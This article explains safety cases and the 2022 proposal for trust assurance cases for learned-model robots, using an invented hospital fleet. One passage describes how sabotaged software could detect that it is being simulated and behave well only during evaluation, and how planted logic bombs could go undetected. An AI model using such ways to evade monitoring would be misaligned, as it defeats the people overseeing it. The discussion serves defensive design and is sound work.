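# Trust assurance cases for AI-controlled robots: extending the safety case

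## What safety cases are, and what trust adds to them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. British operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have submitted safety cases to a regulator for decades. A trust assurance case uses the same method to argue that particular people are justified in trusting a system for particular tasks. It is mainly used for robots controlled by a learned model, because these robots do not behave the same way every time and they work around people in places that nobody can fully describe in advance. A 2022 proposal set out six principles for building a trust assurance case.

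A hypothetical hospital has 20 delivery robots, each working 10 hours a day. A learned model steers them. Each robot also has a stop controller, a simple device independent of the model that brakes when a range sensor detects something too close. The hospital wants fewer than one injurious contact per 100,000 robot-hours. The fleet works 200 robot-hours a day, so it would take 500 days to accumulate 100,000. The managers have to decide whether to let the robots onto the wards long before that, so they need an argument that the robots are safe as well as an operating record.

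### The parts of a case

*The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, 2004) defines a safety case as recorded evidence that provides "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Their approach has three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement that the case sets out to support. Evidence is the test results, analyses, proofs and records that support the lowest-level claims. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes it as the chief novelty of the method. Older standards told developers which evidence to produce but seldom explained why that evidence was enough.

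Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. One common format is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, sets out the rules. Five nodes are enough for a fragment about the invented hospital's stop controller.

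| Node | Shape | Text (invented) | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1, goal | Rectangle | The stop controller halts the robot before it hits anyone hard enough to injure them. | Top of the fragment |
| C1, context | Box with rounded ends | Dry, level corridors on the delivery routes, at speeds up to 1 metre per second | Hollow arrow from G1 |
| A1, assumption | Oval with the letter A | The range sensor registers anyone in the robot's path from at least 50 centimetres away. | Hollow arrow from G1 |
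| G2, goal | Rectangle | The stop controller brings a fully loaded robot to rest within 40 centimetres of a sensor signal. | Solid arrow from G1 |
| Sn1, solution | Circle | Report on 300 braking tests with loaded robots | Solid arrow from G2 |

Goals hold claims, and a solution holds a reference to evidence. A solid arrow runs from a claim to whatever supports it, so the argument reads from the bottom up, with the braking tests supporting G2 and G2 supporting G1. Hollow arrows attach the conditions. C1 limits where the claim applies, which excludes wet floors. A1 is an assumption that the author has deliberately left without evidence, and it applies to the whole argument under G1. A fuller diagram would put a strategy, drawn as a parallelogram in GSN, between the two goals to explain that G2 supports G1 because a robot that has 50 centimetres of warning and needs 40 to stop will stop 10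 centimetres short.

This layout makes the argument easy to attack. If a nurse steps out of a doorway 20 centimetres in front of a robot, A1 is false and G1 loses its support, even if all 300 braking tests went perfectly. The working group says that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true. Even if A1 were true, the fragment would not be a proof, because 300 good stops are only a strong reason to expect another. Rushby calls such arguments inductive and notes that engineers have no generally accepted way of measuring how strong one is, so assessing a case still depends largely on judgement.

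### Why regulated industries adopted them

The alternative to a safety case is a rule that prescribes what to do. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes British rules from 1965 that barred anyone from using a power press after its tools were reset until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Wilkinson, then an official in Australia's offshore safety administration, says many people credited these rules, and the inspectors who enforced them, with a dramatic fall in accidents. Prescription works when the machine is familiar, but according to Rushby, such rules are based on past accidents and don't help people anticipate new kinds of failure.

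The British nuclear industry began using safety cases for plant design after the Windscale accident of 1957. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens generalized the idea, arguing that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the method to the operator. Pressure on governments grew after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. Two years later, a release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy led to a European directive requiring safety reports from hazardous sites.

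The offshore oil industry was late to adopt safety cases. On 6 July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and burned, killing 167 people. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations followed in 1992. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, states that operating an installation without an accepted case would be unlawful after 30 November 1995.

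Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to say how much of that drop was due to safety cases, because the shock of the disaster and new engineering rules also had an effect in those years. When researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE, nine companies acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited the inquiry's report.

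Computers also influenced the development of safety cases. In the late 1970s the UK was considering an American reactor design that relied on computers for more of its functions, including emergency shutdown. Engineers found no good way to fit software into a narrative about plant design, so they required an explicit argument. Even then, most cases were long prose documents. Rushby quotes Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who found in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the reasoning. Notations such as GSN were developed to address this problem.

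A safety case is one kind of assurance case, which uses the same structure of claims, arguments and evidence but can concern any property of a system. *From Safety Cases to Security Cases* (2017), for example, discusses the move to security, where the differences from safety looked awkward but not insurmountable. About two decades ago, Bishop and colleagues used the phrase "trust case" for a case that covers more than one property at once, such as security and reliability. Those are all properties of the machine, whereas the newer trust assurance case also has to deal with the people around the machine.

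### Trust, trustworthiness and assurance

Trust, in this setting, is the nurse's willingness to rely on the robot when something is at stake. Trustworthiness is the robot's property of deserving that reliance. The international standard for assurance, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) follows, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, likewise say an assurance case should provide justifiable confidence in a claim about a critical property. A robot that nobody has examined can therefore be trustworthy without any assurance, and a nurse may trust a robot merely because it has a pleasant voice.

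The nurse's trust in the robot may therefore not match its trustworthiness, and four combinations are possible. If the robot is trustworthy and she trusts it, she walks a patient past it and it carries on with its delivery. If it is trustworthy and she distrusts it, she stands guard over it or takes the linen herself, and the hospital gains nothing from buying it. If it is untrustworthy and she distrusts it, she keeps patients out of its way, which is inconvenient but right. The dangerous combination is an untrustworthy robot that she trusts, because she then turns her back on it while a frail patient is in the corridor.

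So raising trust cannot itself be the aim. A friendlier voice might make more nurses willing to rely on the robots, whether or not the brakes worked. That would save some wasted effort in a hospital with good robots, but where the robots were bad it would endanger people whose distrust had kept them safe. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture on trust and audit, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well. Her example of misplaced trust is the professional investors who gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and her example of misplaced distrust is the parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease. The sensible aim is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches trustworthiness, though measuring it is a separate problem.

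Surveys of trust do not solve this problem. O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those numbers describe attitudes and are not useful evidence of whether a particular doctor or journalist is honest. Similarly, if most nurses at the invented hospital said in a questionnaire that they trusted the robots, the managers could learn something about the nurses but nothing about the robots' braking distance.

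O'Neill also warns that a system of accountability can make an institution more trustworthy without helping outsiders decide whether to trust it, because the evidence is too complicated for them to use. A conventional safety case is open to this objection, or at least was never meant to answer it, since its main reader is a regulator with specialist staff. A case that concludes that nurses have good reason to trust a robot needs to give them some grounds they can assess themselves, not just evidence that only a braking engineer can interpret. Telling the nurses to trust the robot is unlikely to work. The entry on trust in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that people cannot will themselves to trust without any evidence of trustworthiness.

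So trust adds claims about people to claims about the machine. The author must still show that the robot can be relied on for the tasks in question, because without this the case would only be an attempt to persuade people to trust it. The author must also show that the people have usable grounds for relying on the robot, and that they rely on it for those tasks and not for others.

### Three kinds of non-determinism

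Claims about the machine are also harder to support when a learned model controls it. The invented hospital's robots use a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that these models can adapt to unfamiliar objects and surroundings, which earlier robots did badly. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), another survey, describes them as usually opaque and prone to unpredictable behaviour. Safety engineers are already applying their methods to such models in cars, as in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026).

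A system is non-deterministic, in the sense that matters for a trust assurance case, if it can give different outputs for what appears to be the same input. This can happen because the system samples randomly, because it is sensitive to tiny differences in the input, or because the model itself has changed. Each cause makes a different assumption of a conventional safety case harder to justify.

Random sampling happens while the robot is running. Many learned models produce a set of probabilities over possible next movements, and the software draws one of them by chance, so a robot facing an identical scene twice may pass a trolley on the left and then on the right. Passing a test once therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will pass it again. Suppose that at one doorway, one draw in 10,000 sends the robot too close to the frame. A hundred trial runs would miss the fault 99% of the time,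 but if the fleet passes that doorway 1,000 times a day, the fault would occur about once every ten days. Engineers can often remove this variation, for instance by always taking the most probable movement, but a robot without random sampling may still behave erratically.

A camera almost never delivers the same image twice. The light shifts slightly or the sensor adds a little noise, and a learned model may respond to the difference even though no person could see it. *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) discusses pointwise robustness, the property that researchers have tried to verify in response. Let *f* be a classifier, the part of a system that labels what is in an image, and let *x* be one input. The classifier is robust at *x* if *f(y) = f(x)* for every input *y* within a small neighbourhood *η* of *x*. Robustness fails close to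 a boundary between two labels, where a tiny change in the input is enough to switch the label from "person" to "curtain".

Bloomfield and colleagues thought such verification could give little confidence. The choice of *η* is arbitrary, the usual measures of distance between images correspond poorly to what people see, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs *x* at which the property ought to hold. These problems weaken the assumption, which engineers routinely rely on, that a test result also covers nearby untested cases. If the brakes stop a robot carrying 40 kilograms and one carrying 60, they will stop one carrying 50, and physics explains why. There is no comparable reason to think that a model which recognises a nurse in two photographs will recognise her in a third that looks halfway between them.

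Learning and updates replace the function *f* with a different one. The supplier may send new software, or the model may keep training on data from the hospital's own corridors. A conventional case assumes that the system in use is the one that produced the evidence, and after an update that assumption needs its own argument. Tests on the March version support claims about the July version only if someone can show that nothing relevant has changed. A supplier's update has a version number and a date, and the hospital can refuse it, but a model that learns continuously has no obvious point at which to stop and check it.

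A simple stop controller has none of these problems. Its logic is fixed, so G2 holds whatever the learned model does, provided the robot keeps to the speed limit in C1. The rest of the fragment depends more on the learned model, which still chooses the path. A new version that keeps close to the wall will pass nearer to doorways, where people step out with less than 50 centimetres of warning. A1 would then be false more often, even with the same stop controller.

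### Open context

Even a perfectly repeatable robot would have to work in disorderly places such as hospitals. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) defines an open context as a working environment with infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so no description of it can be complete. The environment also keeps changing after the system's release, and entirely new features can appear suddenly. The paper, written mostly by engineers at Bosch, is mainly concerned with automated driving, but its definition also covers mobile robots in public places.

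The assumption most obviously at risk is "All credible hazards have been identified", which the GSN standard uses as an example. A team can come reasonably close to making this true for a closed process by working through the pipes and valves, but a hospital corridor has visitors, drip stands and sometimes a therapy dog, so the list of possible hazards is open-ended.

Statistical testing has a related problem because it relies on test conditions that represent the conditions of use. Poddey and colleagues point out that which conditions are representative depends on the machine. Metal structures may matter a great deal to a system with radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant to one that cannot sense it. A hospital therefore cannot simply reuse test conditions that suited a robot with different sensors.

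Because the context is open, a robot can also meet its specification without doing its job. Poddey and colleagues distinguish the intended purpose, which the developers wrote down, from the aimed purpose, which is what everybody actually wanted. Nobody can foresee every setting, so the written version always leaves something out. Suppose the invented hospital specifies that a robot must stop for people in its path. A resuscitation team runs down a narrow corridor, and the robot stops directly in front of them. The robot has met its specification, so G1 is true, but nobody on the ward wanted it to block the team.

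A safety case may also stop being valid after it is accepted. Poddey and colleagues reject validation "once for all time" for systems of this kind. After an outbreak of infection, the invented hospital might hang plastic curtains across the ward doors. Staff would begin stepping through them into the robots' path, and an assumption that was reasonable when the managers accepted the case would no longer hold, even though the robots had not changed.

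Engineered systems in general have much the same problem. Rushby points out that assurance would ideally cover all the circumstances a system will meet, but the possibilities may be infinite and the resources for exploring them are finite. Chemical plants have also met unexpected circumstances, so robots differ only in degree. The difference is large, though, because a plant operator can fence the site and control what comes in, whereas a delivery robot is only useful if it shares the corridor with patients.

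## The 2022 proposal for AI-controlled robots and its six principles

Cioroaica, Buhnova and colleagues proposed the trust assurance case in *Towards the Concept of Trust Assurance Case* (2022). Four of the six authors worked at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, and the other two at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and the telecoms company Ericsson. The 2022 paper covered AI-controlled safety-critical systems in general. In May 2023, Cioroaica and colleagues published a four-page version about robots at a workshop in Melbourne.

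Other researchers had mostly designed models and algorithms for calculating trust. Cioroaica and colleagues expected each to become obsolete as people understood trust better, so they proposed a set of principles instead.

### Malicious behaviour in a controller that changes

Their main technical worry is sabotage. An AI component that keeps learning during operation can make the robot more useful, but its changing behaviour can also hide an attack. In *A Paradigm for Safe Adaptation of Collaborating Robots*, Cioroaica, Buhnova and Tomur (2022) explain that a change in an intelligent robot's behaviour may be an improvement or a malicious deviation, and that they knew of no engineering solution that could tell the two apart. They thought it very likely that somebody would eventually introduce deliberate faults into a system along with an update. These could include a logic bomb, which is code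 that lies dormant until a moment its author has chosen.

Suppose the invented hospital installs an update in July, and the robots start taking the corner by the pharmacy more tightly at night. The model may have learned that the corridor is usually empty then, or a programmer at the supplier may have planted a fault that will eventually make a robot hit someone. The night staff would see the same behavior in either case. Extra testing before installation would help less than usual, because a planted fault can stay dormant until the tests are over.

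The 2022 proposal is based on the observation that people will entrust themselves to others they don't fully understand if they believe they can remove those others from power. Similarly, a person could trust an AI-controlled robot if something more trusted can take over when the robot deviates. Nobody then has to work out why the robot cut the corner, but the hospital does need to detect the deviation in time and have a safe replacement for the AI component.

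### The six principles

The authors want people to base their trust on observed goals, which are objectives that an observer can see the robot fulfil, such as getting past a parked bed without touching it. In GSN, a goal is instead a claim in an argument.

The first principle is that arguments for changes in behaviour should be visible. People take in pictures quickly, so the 2022 proposal is to show a supervisor images of what the robot is about to do, drawn with a 3D engine such as Unity, which developers mostly use for video games. The proposal compares this with the way GSN makes a safety case's argument visible, but the comparison is loose. A hospital would need both a picture of the new route round the pharmacy corner, to show what had changed, and a GSN diagram, to set out the reasons and evidence for accepting the change.

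Moral considerations come next, and the authors say these need a frame. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, may welcome a robot that reduces deaths, but a deontologist, who judges actions by duties, may reject a machine that occasionally kills people even if society becomes safer overall. Without trying to settle this dispute, the authors ask evaluators to judge the robot in a specified situation, which limits the judgment much as a context node limits a claim in a safety case. An observer could define the situation, and how far the robot may deviate, in a tool such as Blockly, where users build program logic by fitting blocks together. At the invented hospital, a senior nurse might specify whether a robot carrying urgent blood may ask a patient on crutches to wait.

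This makes the question answerable, but the nurse and the patient may still disagree about the answer. *The Concept of Ethical Digital Identities*, another 2022 paper by Cioroaica, Buhnova and colleagues, suggests a commission of accredited experts to oversee such judgements. Experts would write the test scenarios and members of the public would work through them, possibly for pay. Each product would carry a record of the results, including counter-evidence from cases where it could not be trusted. The paper lists an overall trust assurance case, combining ethical and technical evidence, as future work.

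The third principle applies the same framing to the robot's technical setting and surroundings, and it closely matches the use of context in a safety case. If an AI component moves to a new setting, its operators have to adjust the evidence that it behaves well, and adjust its reputation according to how compatible the old and new communities are. A good record on an orthopaedic ward, where most patients move slowly, should count for less on a children's ward, though the proposal doesn't specify how much less.

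Goal prediction, the fourth principle, is the most technically demanding. A simulation predicts what the robot should do, a monitor compares the prediction with what the robot does, and the AI component keeps control only while the two agree. A safety case states its goals clearly, and the authors see goal prediction as extending this practice to a component whose behaviour changes.

The simulation runs a simplified model of the AI component. According to the paper on collaborating robots, predictions have to run faster than real time, and malicious software could detect this, for instance by counting how often it had been in a given state. It could then behave well until the simulation ended. Engineers can hide the passage of time from software, but that takes a lot of computation. Cioroaica and colleagues think a simplified model covering a single concern, such as timing, would be faster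 to run and could keep the software from detecting the evaluation.

The prediction is then only as good as the model. *(Do Not) Trust in Ecosystems*, a set of 2019 slides by Cioroaica, Kuhn and Buhnova, lists as its first open challenge making the simulated copy conform to the software it represents. The later paper on collaborating robots calls for developers to deliver each function with its simplified model. A saboteur at the supplier might therefore be able to alter both.

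The fifth principle, control through simplicity, requires a simpler and highly trusted mechanism that can take over from the AI component. The 2022 proposal gives no counterpart in a safety case, but claims G1 and G2 about the invented hospital's stop controller would fill the role. A simple fallback isn't always right, though, as the robot that stopped in front of the resuscitation team did what a simple fallback would do.

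The final principle is to define acceptance criteria. The proposal treats absolute trust as unobtainable, so developers need to know how much evidence is enough. The criteria should specify what a system must achieve but not how, so that suppliers can change their technology without a new standard. The invented hospital's target for injurious contacts has this form, since it mentions neither cameras nor neural networks. The proposal links this principle to certification under existing standards. The principle's nearest equivalent in a safety case is the target in the top claim.

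The 2022 proposal suggests dynamic contracts for the connections between components. Each contract states what a component requires from the others and what it guarantees. For example, the stop controller might guarantee to halt the robot within 40 centimetres, provided the other components keep the robot's speed to 1 metre per second or less.

### One decision, from scene to reputation score

The 2022 proposal also includes a sketch of an architecture. The following example uses its components with invented details. Robot 7 is carrying linen along a corridor where a porter has left a bed against the left-hand wall.

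The scene is the situation as a human evaluator sees it. It combines several context models, here a map of the corridor, the position of the bed and the usual movements of people at that hour. The system model represents the robot, including its AI component. A simulation runs the system model within the scene and produces a predicted goal: the robot will pass to the right of the bed at between 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second and stay at least 40 centimetres away from it.

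The real robot then starts to pass the bed. The monitor measures a speed of 0.7 metres per second, which is within the range, but a gap of only 25 centimetres. It reports the deviation to the decision control, which either leaves the AI component in charge or switches to the automated control, the simple fallback. Here it switches, and the robot brakes. The hospital's stop controller could serve as the automated control if engineers gave it a second input in addition to the range sensor, but they would have to show that the new input could never prevent it from braking.

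Afterwards the results go into a reputation score. The narrow gap counts against the robot on the technical side. A nurse who reviews the scene might add a moral judgement, perhaps that the robot frightened the patient.

Delay is a practical problem, because a robot moving at 0.7 metres per second travels 35 centimetres if a prediction arrives half a second late. In the paper on collaborating robots, Cioroaica and colleagues run the heavy simulation in the cloud, which sends the robots a range of trusted values, but each robot makes the final safety decision. If the hospital's network failed, the robots could still brake, but they would receive no new predictions.

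The monitor also doesn't show why the gap was too small. Someone may have sabotaged the model, the model may have learned a better route, or the map may have put the bed 15 centimetres from its true position. Buhnova (2022), in *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything*, warns that a very sensitive comparison can flag a well-behaved machine because the description of its expected behaviour was slightly inaccurate. If each hospital robot made one such decision a minute, the fleet would make 12,000 a day, and a false alarm rate of 1% would cause 120 needless stops a day. Widening the permitted range would reduce the stops, but it would also let a saboteur change the robots' behaviour more without being detected.

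### Handing supervision from people to monitors

At first, a person supervises the technical and moral sides of the robot's behaviour and can trigger the fallback. Monitors then gradually take over the technical supervision. The invented hospital would want this, since having one person watch each robot would take 200 hours of supervision a day.

The gradual approach goes back to *Building trust in the untrustable*, an earlier paper on self-driving cars by Cioroaica, Bühnová and colleagues (2020). They observed that the public reacts more strongly to the failures of autonomous systems than to human errors, even where the human errors may carry more risk. They proposed building trust through new habits, with software agents replacing human actions step by step and earning a reputation along the way. In a set of slides, *Trusting the Untrustable*, Cioroaica (2020) illustrated this with a system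 of four functions that pass to software agents one at a time.

In the 2020 scheme, software gradually takes over the driving, whereas in the trust assurance case the AI component already controls the robot and software takes over monitoring it. Handing over monitoring calls for more caution because a faulty monitor can leave other faults undetected.

People continue moral supervision for longer. A monitor can compare a gap of 25 centimetres with a limit of 40, but the authors set no such limits for the human side of the evaluation, which depends on users' expectations and subjective moral judgements. No sensor can measure whether a robot was right to hurry a patient on crutches, and staff on two wards might reasonably disagree about it. The authors don't say when moral supervision should end, or whether it should.

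They also give no test for when a monitor is ready to replace a person on the technical side. The hospital could run the two in parallel. Suppose that in one month the supervisor stopped robots 40 times and the monitor would have stopped them in 38 of those cases. The managers would need to examine the other two before handing over to the monitor. They couldn't rely on staff being used to the monitor, because people can also get used to a bad one.

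### What the proposal leaves open

The workshop paper contains no completed trust assurance case, no experiment, no formula for the reputation score and no value for any threshold. It presents the proposal as a concept, with further investigation planned. More fundamentally, it gives no example of a top-level claim. The proposed architecture determines what controls the robot at each moment and produces a score, but someone would still have to write the argument for why that score gives a nurse good reason to walk a patient past the robot.

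The missing formula matters because the result depends heavily on it. Buhnova lists several common ways of combining measurements into a trust score, the simplest being a weighted sum. Suppose a hospital robot scores 0.95 on technical behaviour and 0.40 on moral behaviour, and its managers require a score above 0.70. With equal weights the total is 0.675 and the robot fails. If the technical score counts for 80%, the total is 0.84 and the robot passes. New machines also need a starting score, which Buhnova reports existing schemes set somewhere between 0 and 0.5. A good machine that starts near 0 may never get the chance to prove itself, while a malicious one that starts near 0.5 may do harm before anyone identifies it.

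A later paper on humanoid robots, *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), does give an explicit formula for trust, *T(t) = 1 − P(t)*, where *P(t)* is the estimated probability of an accident at time *t*. If that probability rises from 0.02 to 0.10, trust falls from 0.98 to 0.90 and the robot moves more cautiously. *T* is a usable control signal, but the paper defines trust as the machine's internal confidence and expressly excludes human attitudes, so *T* could be 0.98 even if a nurse were terrified of the robot.

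Cioroaica and colleagues also draw too sharp a contrast between safety cases and trust assurance cases. They call the safety case a static tool that relies on text and on evidence from development, whereas a trust assurance case would use evidence that the system computes while it runs. But safety researchers were already working on run-time evidence. For the dynamic contracts, the workshop paper cites a 2013 article on the conditional safety certification of adaptive systems, co-written by Daniel Schneider, who also co-wrote the trust assurance case proposal. In the paper on collaborating robots, Cioroaica and colleagues acknowledge that others had proposed run-time assurance cases. The aim of justifying trust was not new either. In 2003, *An approach to trust case development* described a trust case as a complete and explicit argument justifying trust in a computer system in a given context.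 The 2022 proposal mainly adds the combination of run-time checks with moral judgement and a gradual handover of supervision.

### Work since 2022

Very little work seems to have followed directly from the proposal. As of the end of 2026, no published trust assurance case appears to apply the six principles to a real robot. RankDBLP's *Emilia Cioroaica*, a listing of the lead author's papers, has nothing later than 2023, though such listings can miss work.

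Buhnova and others at Masaryk University have continued to study trust, mostly between machines. *Digital Twins for Trust Building in Autonomous Drones through Dynamic Safety Evaluation* (Iqbal, Bühnová and Cioroaica, 2023) applied run-time checking to drones. *Trust Management between Systems*, a web page from the university's Lasaris laboratory, describes a 2025 "trust-assurance method" that classifies the drones in a swarm as trusted or malicious. Researchers tested that method against several kinds of attack, which is more testing than the 2022 proposal received, but it only labels each drone and gives no argument addressed to a person. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (Bangui, Ge and Buhnova, 2026) reviewed deep-learning methods for managing trust. *A Trust Governance Architecture for Ethical-Aware Autonomous Systems in Smart Ecosystems* (Kusnirakova, Memon and colleagues,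 2026) proposed layers of control for groups of autonomous systems. Like the 2022 proposal, it is a new-ideas paper concerned with both trust and ethics, but the two share no authors.

Other groups appear to have reached similar ideas independently. *Fair by design* (2024) defines a "trustworthy and ethical assurance case" as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is trustworthy and ethically acceptable. Its example starts from an explicit top-level claim that a piece of clinical decision-support software is fair. In this respect it is closer to a conventional assurance case than the 2022 proposal is.

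In *The Trust-Safety Divide*, Salehi Fathabadi (2025) argues that research on proving robots safe and research on how people come to trust them are still largely separate. The paper does not discuss the trust assurance case. It suggests formally defining a robot's action as trustworthy for a given user and context if the action is explainable at that user's level of expertise, predictable for the task and safe within the constraints of the setting. Specifying the user improves on a single reputation score. However, Salehi Fathabadi would define each condition using behaviours that studies have found to correlate with human trust, and people sometimes trust machines that don't deserve it.

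The closest experimental work to goal prediction is in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which covers several systems for learned robots. One turns a spoken or written request into an explicit plan that a person can review and correct, and the researchers evaluated it on 150 instructions in five real-world environments. Another generates a robot's actions together with predictions of their effects, which the researchers compared with what actually happened. Because the same system produces both the action and the prediction, a fault could distort both. The 2022 proposal tries to reduce this risk by running a separate model. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* cautions that predicted effects are not independent measurements of success, and it leaves assurance across the combined systems as the next step.

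## Stating whose trust is sought, for which tasks and in which places

The top-level claim of a trust assurance case has to name the people whose trust is sought, the tasks and the places, and it has to be one that evidence could refute. "The robots can be trusted" would be a poor claim because no test could show it to be false. If a robot hit a visitor in the car park, its supplier could reply that nobody was supposed to trust it there.

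### Different people need different arguments

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit that does research for the government, Tate (2021) calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions. When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things. The people it is meant to work with also dependably use it correctly.

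The last condition, that people use the system correctly, is easy to overlook. Tate's example is a self-driving car that occasionally needs its driver to take decisive action after hours of boredom. People are very bad at that, so the car can't be trustworthy however well it drives. He also cites software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice. In a trust assurance case, the claim that people will use the robot correctly is therefore separate from the claims about the robot itself.

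Tate calls a system "assured" when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. Whether a system is assured depends on whose trust is needed, how much confidence they require given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the evidence justifies. He compares machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could support.

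The same evidence won't satisfy everyone. According to Tate, a vendor wants to know that the product will be profitable and the liability acceptable, while a buyer wants it to be safe and worth the price. Regulators need evidence that it conforms to laws and standards. The public wants reassurance that it won't harm people who didn't buy it. The aim for operators is appropriate reliance, which also depends on training, familiarity and the design of the controls.

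When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. Tate points out that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well influence the public. It is some evidence that the aircraft was safe, since the crew were presumably well placed to judge it. But it shows only what they believed, and the publicity would have been just as persuasive if they had been wrong.

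Tate's main argument is that developers can't "build in" trust, because no known design method produces appropriate trust in advance. A watchmaker can build in accuracy at the workbench, but developers often need trial and error with users and the public to find out what information lets those people trust a machine appropriately. He doesn't think transparency solves the problem either, because an operator deciding when to rely on a machine generally needs a different explanation than a regulator does.

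This dispute is partly about words. Tate acknowledges that some engineers who write about building in trust mean building systems that deserve it. He also thinks designers have to plan early for how people and machines will interact, because later changes to training or screens usually can't fix a bad plan. So he considers design very important but not sufficient. In the invented hospital, the supplier can fit each robot with a status light, but the hospital has to watch nurses on a busy ward to find out whether they notice it.

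### What the claim has to specify

Tate would replace general talk of trust with a finite list of stakeholders and claims, each with its own argument, evidence and level of confidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from Xspark AI and four Chinese universities, gives a more detailed list of what a claim contains. Its top-level claim identifies the versions of the system and model, the range of tasks, the robot's body and tools, the operating domain, the authority structure, the capability required and the acceptable risk. A trust assurance case needs all of these, and it also needs to state who is relying on the robot and how much confidence that person needs, two items that Tate includes but the survey's list omits.

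The version and the body matter because changing either can invalidate earlier tests. For example, if the invented hospital fitted its robots with taller linen cages, the extra weight could lengthen the braking distance and the cage might block a camera.

The list of tasks guards against gradual expansion of the robots' use. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where one difficulty raised was repurposing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits. A night manager at the hospital might see that the robots carry linen reliably and start sending oxygen cylinders with them. The evidence would then no longer cover the robots' work, even though nobody had changed the robots.

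The authority structure determines who may give instructions. This matters for a robot that accepts spoken requests, since a visitor could ask it to follow him to the car park. The hospital might let only logged-in ward staff assign deliveries but let anyone tell a robot to stop.

The right claim also depends on who is making it. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, explain that a component supplier makes claims about the component, a manufacturer about the intended use of the whole system, and an operating company about its actual use. The supplier's assumptions affect what the operating company has to do. If a component detects workers with an infrared camera, it has to detect their body heat through their clothes, so the operating company may have to restrict what they wear. Similarly, the supplier of the hospital's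 stop controller might have assumed that people are upright, so the hospital would have to check whether the range sensor also registers a patient who has fallen.

Adler and Klaes propose two criteria for judging whether a learned model's risk is acceptable. Its developers should reduce the probability of each critical failure as far as reasonably practicable, and the resulting risk should meet a numerical target. Both criteria are needed, because a hospital could meet its target while refusing to put a cheap mirror at a blind corner, or do everything practicable and still have a dangerous robot.

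A limit on harm also needs a requirement for useful work, because a fleet that made no deliveries would injure nobody. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* combines the two in a safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose the hospital's robots attempt 1,000 deliveries. They complete 930 safely and another 28 after passing too close to someone. They abandon 40 safely and 2 unsafely. The completion rate is 95.8%, but the safe-success rate is 93%. The survey recommends reporting the severity of violations as well, because the rate counts a hard collision and a minor breach the same.

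### Describing an open context

The operating domain is the hardest item to write because a hospital is an open context. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* rejects labels such as "indoor operation" because they leave out variables that directly affect risk, including loads, contact and how close people come to the robot.

The description therefore needs a rule for conditions its author didn't think of. ASAM's *OpenODD*, a standard for describing the conditions in which automated vehicles may drive, provides two. The restrictive mode excludes anything unspecified, whereas the permissive mode includes it, as *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (Felske, Redenius and colleagues, 2025) explains. An author can choose a mode for the whole description or for each attribute.

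Restrictive mode works well for places, since a new corridor stays out of bounds until someone has tested it. It works badly for objects. If the hospital listed beds, drip stands and wheelchairs, a bunch of balloons would put a robot outside its domain, and the robot would have to recognise that balloons weren't on the list. A permissive rule is more practical for objects, requiring the robot to keep clear of anything its range sensor detects.

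Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, took a similar approach to package-delivery robots under development at the University of York. They started with broad categories and a requirement to detect objects without classifying them, then added detail when the safety analysis showed it was needed. They had considered listing every conceivable object by properties such as size, colour and texture, but rejected this because much of the detail might not affect safety. The safety analysis identified a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container as difficult for the sensors. In laboratory tests, no single sensor detected all three in every kind of light.

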